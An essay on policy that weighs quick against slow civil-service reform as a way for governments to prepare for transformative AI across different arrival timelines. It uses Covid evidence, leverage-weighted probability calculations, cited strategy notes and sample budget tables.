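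Infection rates were more clearly related to trust and corruption. They were lower where people trusted the government and one another, and where corruption was less common. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, there would have been about 13% fewer infections worldwide. For trust in other people, the figure is about 40%. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish.

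Civil-service reform can plausibly reduce corruption, for example by replacing patronage with merit hiring, and honest, competent service might gradually raise trust in government. Reform has no obvious way to make strangers trust one another. Lower corruption and higher trust in government are among the slowest benefits of reform, so the study gives some support to starting early.

The evidence gives less support to the conclusion that preparation is useless. Pandemic preparedness scores rate laboratories, emergency plans and laws, and a country can have all of these on paper without being able to use them. The United States ranked first on one leading index in 2019, then had far more Covid deaths per person than many countries ranked below it. This looks like the isomorphic mimicry that Pritchett and de Weijer describe, and ratings of governments' readiness for AI could mislead in the same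 way.

Later research casts doubt on the comparison. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully. If two countries each have 1,000 deaths, and the better-prepared one records 90% of them while the other records 45%, the better-prepared country appears to have twice as many. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates that try to correct for missing cases, so their result is less exposed to this error, but it depends on how good the corrections are. An earlier study by Ledesma and others, from 2023, adjusted excess deaths for under-reporting and age, and found that better-prepared countries did have lower death rates.

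South Korea shows how one specific reform can help. After handling a 2015 outbreak of the coronavirus MERS badly, it created a way to approve medical tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 it approved its first commercial COVID-19 test about two weeks after its first confirmed case. One success doesn't show how often such reforms work, but this reform gave officials a power they needed immediately and would have struggled to create in two weeks.

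The pandemic lasted years, so it resembles a long AI transition more than a takeoff lasting months. It also required billions of people to change their behaviour, which is probably why trust mattered so much. The response to an AI incident may depend mainly on a few companies and a few dozen officials. Public trust would matter more if AI caused widespread job losses and a government had to persuade people that its plan for sharing the costs was fair.

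## Should effort go to short or long timelines, and is slow reform a good hedge?

Slow civil-service reform is a good hedge only if it lasts much longer than a quick reform or does much more good when it works. A quick reform is more likely to mature before transformative AI arrives on every timeline, even long ones, so the possibility that transformative AI is decades away isn't enough to justify a ten-year reform. The slow reform might need to do about 1.6 times as much good as a quick one if long timelines offer the most leverage, and 2.6 times as much if short timelines do.

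### Probability, leverage and payoff

To compare projects, we need three numbers for each timeline: the probability that it is the true one, the leverage that effort would have in it, and the chance that the project pays off in time. Multiplying them and adding up the results gives the project's priority:

priority = Σ (probability × leverage × chance of paying off in time)

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2028 and an 80% chance that it arrives in 2040. She also thinks effort does five times as much good if the earlier date is right. For a one-year project, the earlier date adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected value and the later date adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half of the value comes from the less likely date. For a six-year project, the earlier date adds nothing, because the project would finish after 2028.

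Leverage in this formula means the good that effort does once it has paid off. Otherwise the delay would count against slow reforms twice.

### Why short timelines might deserve more effort

Many people who work on AI safety argue that effort does more good when aimed at short timelines, because they are more neglected. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, few people will have had time to prepare for it. If ten times as many people are preparing by 2038, and the value of adding one more falls in proportion to their number, that person will do only a tenth as much good. Short timelines also look more dangerous, since companies and governments would have less time to make AI safe, so there is more risk to reduce.

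Short timelines are also easier to plan for, because we know roughly which companies would build the AI and who would be in government. And work aimed at an early date often remains useful later. A team that learns to test AI models in 2027 could still be testing them in 2035, but a recruitment system introduced in 2026 would do little in a crisis in 2028.

Some people conclude that governments should prepare for short timelines now and start slow projects later if there is time. The arrival model partly supports this view. If a government delays a ten-year reform until the end of 2030, the reform's chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives falls only from 35% to 29%. Spending those four years focusing on urgent work could be worth that loss, though governments that postpone a difficult reform don't always return to it.

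### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published in January, argues that this case overlooks how good the future would be if people did avert disaster. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It also separates two kinds of benefit:

- reducing the risk that AI takes over, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover;
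- improving that future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, which is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

Two researchers each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by guessing the chance of avoiding each of four other failures and multiplying those chances. A value of 1 would mean near-certainty of an almost ideal future. The first four rows below show one researcher's guesses, each of which assumes humanity has avoided the failures in the rows above it.

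| Failure to avoid | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| War, engineered pandemics or similar catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People settle on bad values, or can't strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **Value of the future, first researcher** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
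| **Value of the future, second researcher** | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both researchers think reducing takeover risk is most valuable if AI research is automated in 2035. By their estimates, removing one percentage point of risk then is worth as much as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. If automation comes by 2027, they worry that a small group could seize power and that people would make lasting decisions in a hurry. They think China is much more likely to lead by 2045, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely there than in the United States.

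Forethought thinks people who already understand AI and can start immediately may well achieve that larger reduction in 2027, so they should concentrate on short timelines. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend large sums well quickly, so they should aim closer to 2035. Overall, work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years.

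The note tentatively favours focusing on timelines longer than ten years when trying to improve the future in other ways. Society would have more time to learn how to prevent a takeover, so improvements would be less likely to go to waste. But the researchers are unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or on short ones.

The arithmetic is less solid than the table suggests. The first researcher's guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. The two researchers also disagree about the value of the future by a factor of three to five, mainly because one is much more pessimistic about people's values. They agree on where 2035 ranks, but they discussed the question with each other, so this isn't independent confirmation. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. It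 regards the main lesson as the conceptual point that anyone comparing timelines should consider the value of the future as well as the size of the risk.

One of its arguments for longer timelines doesn't transfer well to governments. The note predicts that the people and money devoted to AI safety will keep growing, perhaps by 10–25% a year. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, bases this on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Over eight years, resources would roughly double at 10% a year and grow about sixfold at 25%. A personnel ministry has no reason to expect similar growth.

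Forethought also thinks governments are more likely to control AI projects on long timelines. It counts this as a disadvantage because the AI safety community has better access to companies. But government control probably strengthens the case for civil-service reform, because the quality of officials matters more if governments run the projects. This argument applies only to countries that have a say in the projects. If China leads, better officials in Britain or the United States may have less influence over what happens.

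### What leverage does to the odds

We can add leverage to the earlier calculation by changing the weights on the short, medium and long timelines. Suppose all three are equally likely, but effort does four times as much good on the short timeline as on the long one, and twice as much on the medium one. The weights are then 4:2:1, and for a ten-year reform the average is:

(4 × 1% + 2 × 31% + 1 × 74%) ÷ 7 = 20%

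| Payoff lag | Equal leverage | Most on short timelines (4:2:1) | Most on medium timelines (1:2:1) | Most on long timelines (1:2:4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 62% | 48% | 64% | 76% |
| 5 years | 51% | 34% | 52% | 67% |
| 10 years | 35% | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| 20 years | 22% | 11% | 19% | 34% |

Except in the equal-leverage column, the figures give more weight to the timelines where success matters more, so they are no longer probabilities that a reform matures in time.

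The ratios of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4 are only illustrations, and both are more extreme than Forethought's estimates of the value of the future. Weighting by those estimates gives a ten-year reform an average of 31% with the first researcher's figures and 35% with the second's, close to the result for equal leverage. These weights leave out how much risk people could remove on each timeline, which might differ by a factor of four or more.

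Quick reforms score higher in every column, but by different amounts. If leverage is equal and success rates are the same as before, a ten-year reform has to do about twice as much good as a three-year one to be equally worthwhile. It has to do 2.6 times as much if the leverage ratio is 4:2:1, and about 1.6 times as much if the ratio is 1:2:4.

### Which work to do early

Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that work on a specific danger is usually better done late, because people are "nearsighted" about the future and can see what the danger looks like only when it is closer. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it could easily address the wrong problem.

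Other work is better done early. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. An organisation that improves its abilities early can use them for longer, and recruiting people who go on to recruit others can multiply the effort available later. Some work also has to start early because its steps must be done in order. Ord was least sure how much this last consideration matters.

A better civil service fits much of this description. The ability to hire well and buy computer systems sensibly will be useful whether AI's main effect is unemployment or cyberattacks. By contrast, detailed rules for today's AI models could be obsolete by 2030. The stages of a reform also have to happen partly in sequence, because officials need years to gain experience and that can't be rushed.

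But Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, so he expected 25 to 35 years to prepare. If transformative AI is two years away, the time for building general abilities has mostly passed and specific preparations should come first. His reasoning supports slow reform only to the extent that long timelines are still likely.

*Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the possibility that AI arrives first. The reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. The paper doesn't settle whether this is true of a ten-year civil-service reform compared with the quick alternatives. It calls for governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suggests that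 people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects.

### Building capacity before governments need it

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should avoid detailed AI regulation for now while preparing to regulate competently if they have to. It takes years to recruit rare experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. A government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably have missed the best time to act.

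This argument depends on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government will need a large AI inspectorate in 2032. The inspectorate would cost £100 million and, if needed, prevent £250 million of harm. Building all of it now has an expected return of 0.3 × 250 − 100 = −£25 million. The government could instead spend £10 million now on a core team and legal powers, then pay the £100 million only if it needs the rest. The expected return would be 0.3 × (250 − 100) − 10 = £35 million.

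Giving agencies flexible legal powers is one of the less demanding options. California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's leading systems on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, according to Winter and Bullock. Changing the threshold would have required another bill, but an agency with the authority to update it could have responded much sooner.

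The option is worth having only if the warning comes early enough. If the rest of the inspectorate takes three years to build, the government has to know by 2029 that it will be needed. A ten-year reform would require ten years' warning, which nobody can promise. Slow reform is therefore a good option mainly when a government can do the slow part cheaply in advance and finish quickly once the need is clear.

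Winter and Bullock go further and say governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on this kind of preparation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they argue, a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify it many times over. This argument may justify increasing the total budget, but it doesn't help a government choose between projects, because almost any relevant project would pass the same test. Governments also have a limited number of capable officials, however much they are willing to spend.

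Most of their proposals would take less time than reforming a whole civil service. They want companies to report more to regulators, whistleblowers to be protected, and testing bodies to be better funded. They also want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, to have a reserve for emergencies. A few determined agencies could do much of this in two or three years. Their essay therefore supports starting early more clearly than it supports starting a ten-year reform.

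Critics could reply that governments with more capacity will use it unwisely, by regulating too soon or punishing political enemies. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They think a government that is very good at testing AI models is much less dangerous than one that can seize control of an AI company, which seems right. Civil-service reform is harder to classify, since capable officials could help a bad government as well as a good one.

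Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, makes a similar case in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He compares preparation to buying a fire extinguisher for a house that probably won't burn down. Major laws tend to follow a shock after years of little change. For example, the United States created NASA within a year of Sputnik's launch. If nobody has worked out good policies beforehand, politicians will use whatever ideas are available.

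Watney, however, doubts there is time for a decade of trial and error. He wants to compress that learning into a few years, perhaps by building technical bodies outside government and attaching them to the bureaucracy later. He estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tests AI models, would need only about $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI plan. He presents this approach as a strategy and doesn't test whether outside bodies survive the move into government. If they do, a government could get some of the benefits of reform without waiting for the whole civil service to change.

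### Do quick reforms hedge just as well?

Even on the long timeline, a three-year reform has a 91% chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives, compared with 74% for a ten-year reform. A government that wants protection in case AI arrives late could still choose fast reforms, such as training its officials and fixing its worst rules now, and have the benefits in 2040 if they last.

The benefits of quick reforms may not last. Suppose a quick reform takes three years to mature and its benefits disappear five years later. It then helps only if AI arrives between three and eight years after the start. The chance of that is 23% on the short timeline, 31% on the medium and 13% on the long, or 22% on average. A ten-year reform with permanent benefits has a 35% chance of being in place when AI arrives, so it could be the better choice even if its benefits were no larger.

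The government could also repeat the quick reform whenever the benefits fade. It would pay for later rounds only if transformative AI hadn't arrived yet, and could change them to suit the AI available at the time. This would work well for training courses, but not for experienced senior managers, who take many years to develop. Slow reform is most useful for what repeated quick reforms can't supply.

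### Will the next government undo it?

A slow reform is a poor hedge if a later government reverses it before AI arrives. Suppose that, once a reform has matured, there is a constant yearly chance that a government undoes it, so that half of such reforms survive for *h* years. With a median wait of *m* years for transformative AI, the chance that a reform with lag *L* matures and is still in place when AI arrives is:

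2^(−*L*/*m*) × *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

If *h* is 20 years, a ten-year reform's average chance falls from 35% to 20%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the medium and long timelines, where the hedge is meant to work. On the long timeline, the chance drops from 74% to 34%. A three-year reform's chance also falls, from 62% to 40%.

The 20-year figure is only an example, and history suggests that how long reforms last varies widely. Merit hiring in the US government spread for decades after 1883, while Britain's science and technology department lasted just over three years. Watney worries about institutions that one administration builds and the next one guts, and recommends winning support from several parties at the start.

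Writing a reform into law should also help it last. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became US law in 2023, so a new law is unlikely to be reversed soon. But the difficulty of passing laws also makes this kind of reform slower. A president can issue an executive order in a day, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, as happened to President Biden's order on AI.

### What else the money and people could do

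A funder also has to ask whether someone else would pay for the reform anyway. A 50% chance of that halves the expected good her money does. With equal leverage, a slow reform would then have to do about four times as much good as a quick one that nobody else would fund.

Governments have many reasons unrelated to AI to improve their civil services, and the World Bank lends poorer countries money to do so. AI-specific work can be short of money even when it is cheap. Watney blames inertia and low political interest for the underfunding of the American testing body, and Winter and Bullock say its British counterpart receives about ten times as much. So a philanthropist who cares mainly about AI would probably add more by supporting AI-specific work. But slow reform can be neglected too, since its benefits often arrive after the next election.

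For a minister, better recruitment may be worth the cost even if AI never transforms anything, provided it leads to fewer benefit errors and cheaper hospitals. She can treat any protection it offers if transformative AI arrives late as a bonus, whereas a funder concerned only with AI has to justify the whole cost by that protection.

Watney expects philanthropy's main shortage to be people with good judgement, and governments are probably also shorter of such people than of money. If a ministry has ten managers who can lead a difficult change, assigning five of them to a ten-year personnel reform could halve what it does about AI in the next three years. A reform that also merges departments would cause early disruption as well.

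### Three sample budgets

Suppose a government has £100 million to divide between reforms that take three years and reforms that take ten. Half of the quick reforms work, as do 45% of the slow ones. Each £1 million earns one point if spent on a quick reform and two if spent on a slow one, provided the reform works and matures before transformative AI arrives. The table shows the expected points, assuming that the three timelines are equally likely.

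| Budget | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Average, equal leverage | Average, 4:2:1 | Average, 1:2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 13 | 35 | 46 | 31 | 24 | 38 |
| 70% quick, 30% slow | 9 | 33 | 52 | 31 | 22 | 40 |
| 30% quick, 70% slow | 4 | 30 | 60 | 32 | 20 | 44 |

With equal leverage the budgets score almost the same, because a slow reform that does twice as much good per pound as a quick one only just makes up for its lower chance of success. If both did the same good per pound, the averages would be 31, 27 and 21, and the government should spend everything on quick reforms. In the last two columns the ranking depends on leverage, but the differences are fairly small.

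The mostly slow budget scores only 4 points on the short timeline, compared with 13 for the all-quick budget. A government that fears an early crisis more than it values a good result in 2045 might reasonably reject the mostly slow budget, even though the averages are tied.

The table leaves out diminishing returns, which are a good reason to mix quick and slow reforms. A government will fund its best quick reforms first and may soon run short of good ones. If the last £30 million of quick spending did half as much good as the rest, the all-quick budget's average would fall from 31 to about 27 with equal leverage, while the 70–30 budget would stay at 31. The 70–30 budget would also score higher with the 4:2:1 weights, at 22 points to 20, even though those weights emphasise short timelines.

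How much is lost by splitting effort between quick and slow reforms also depends on who does the work. A specialist who can test AI models this year should probably not spend it redesigning an entrance exam. But once a recruitment expert in the personnel ministry has helped fill the urgent posts, she may have little to add to the testing, so she could work on the slower reform without taking much away from the quick ones.
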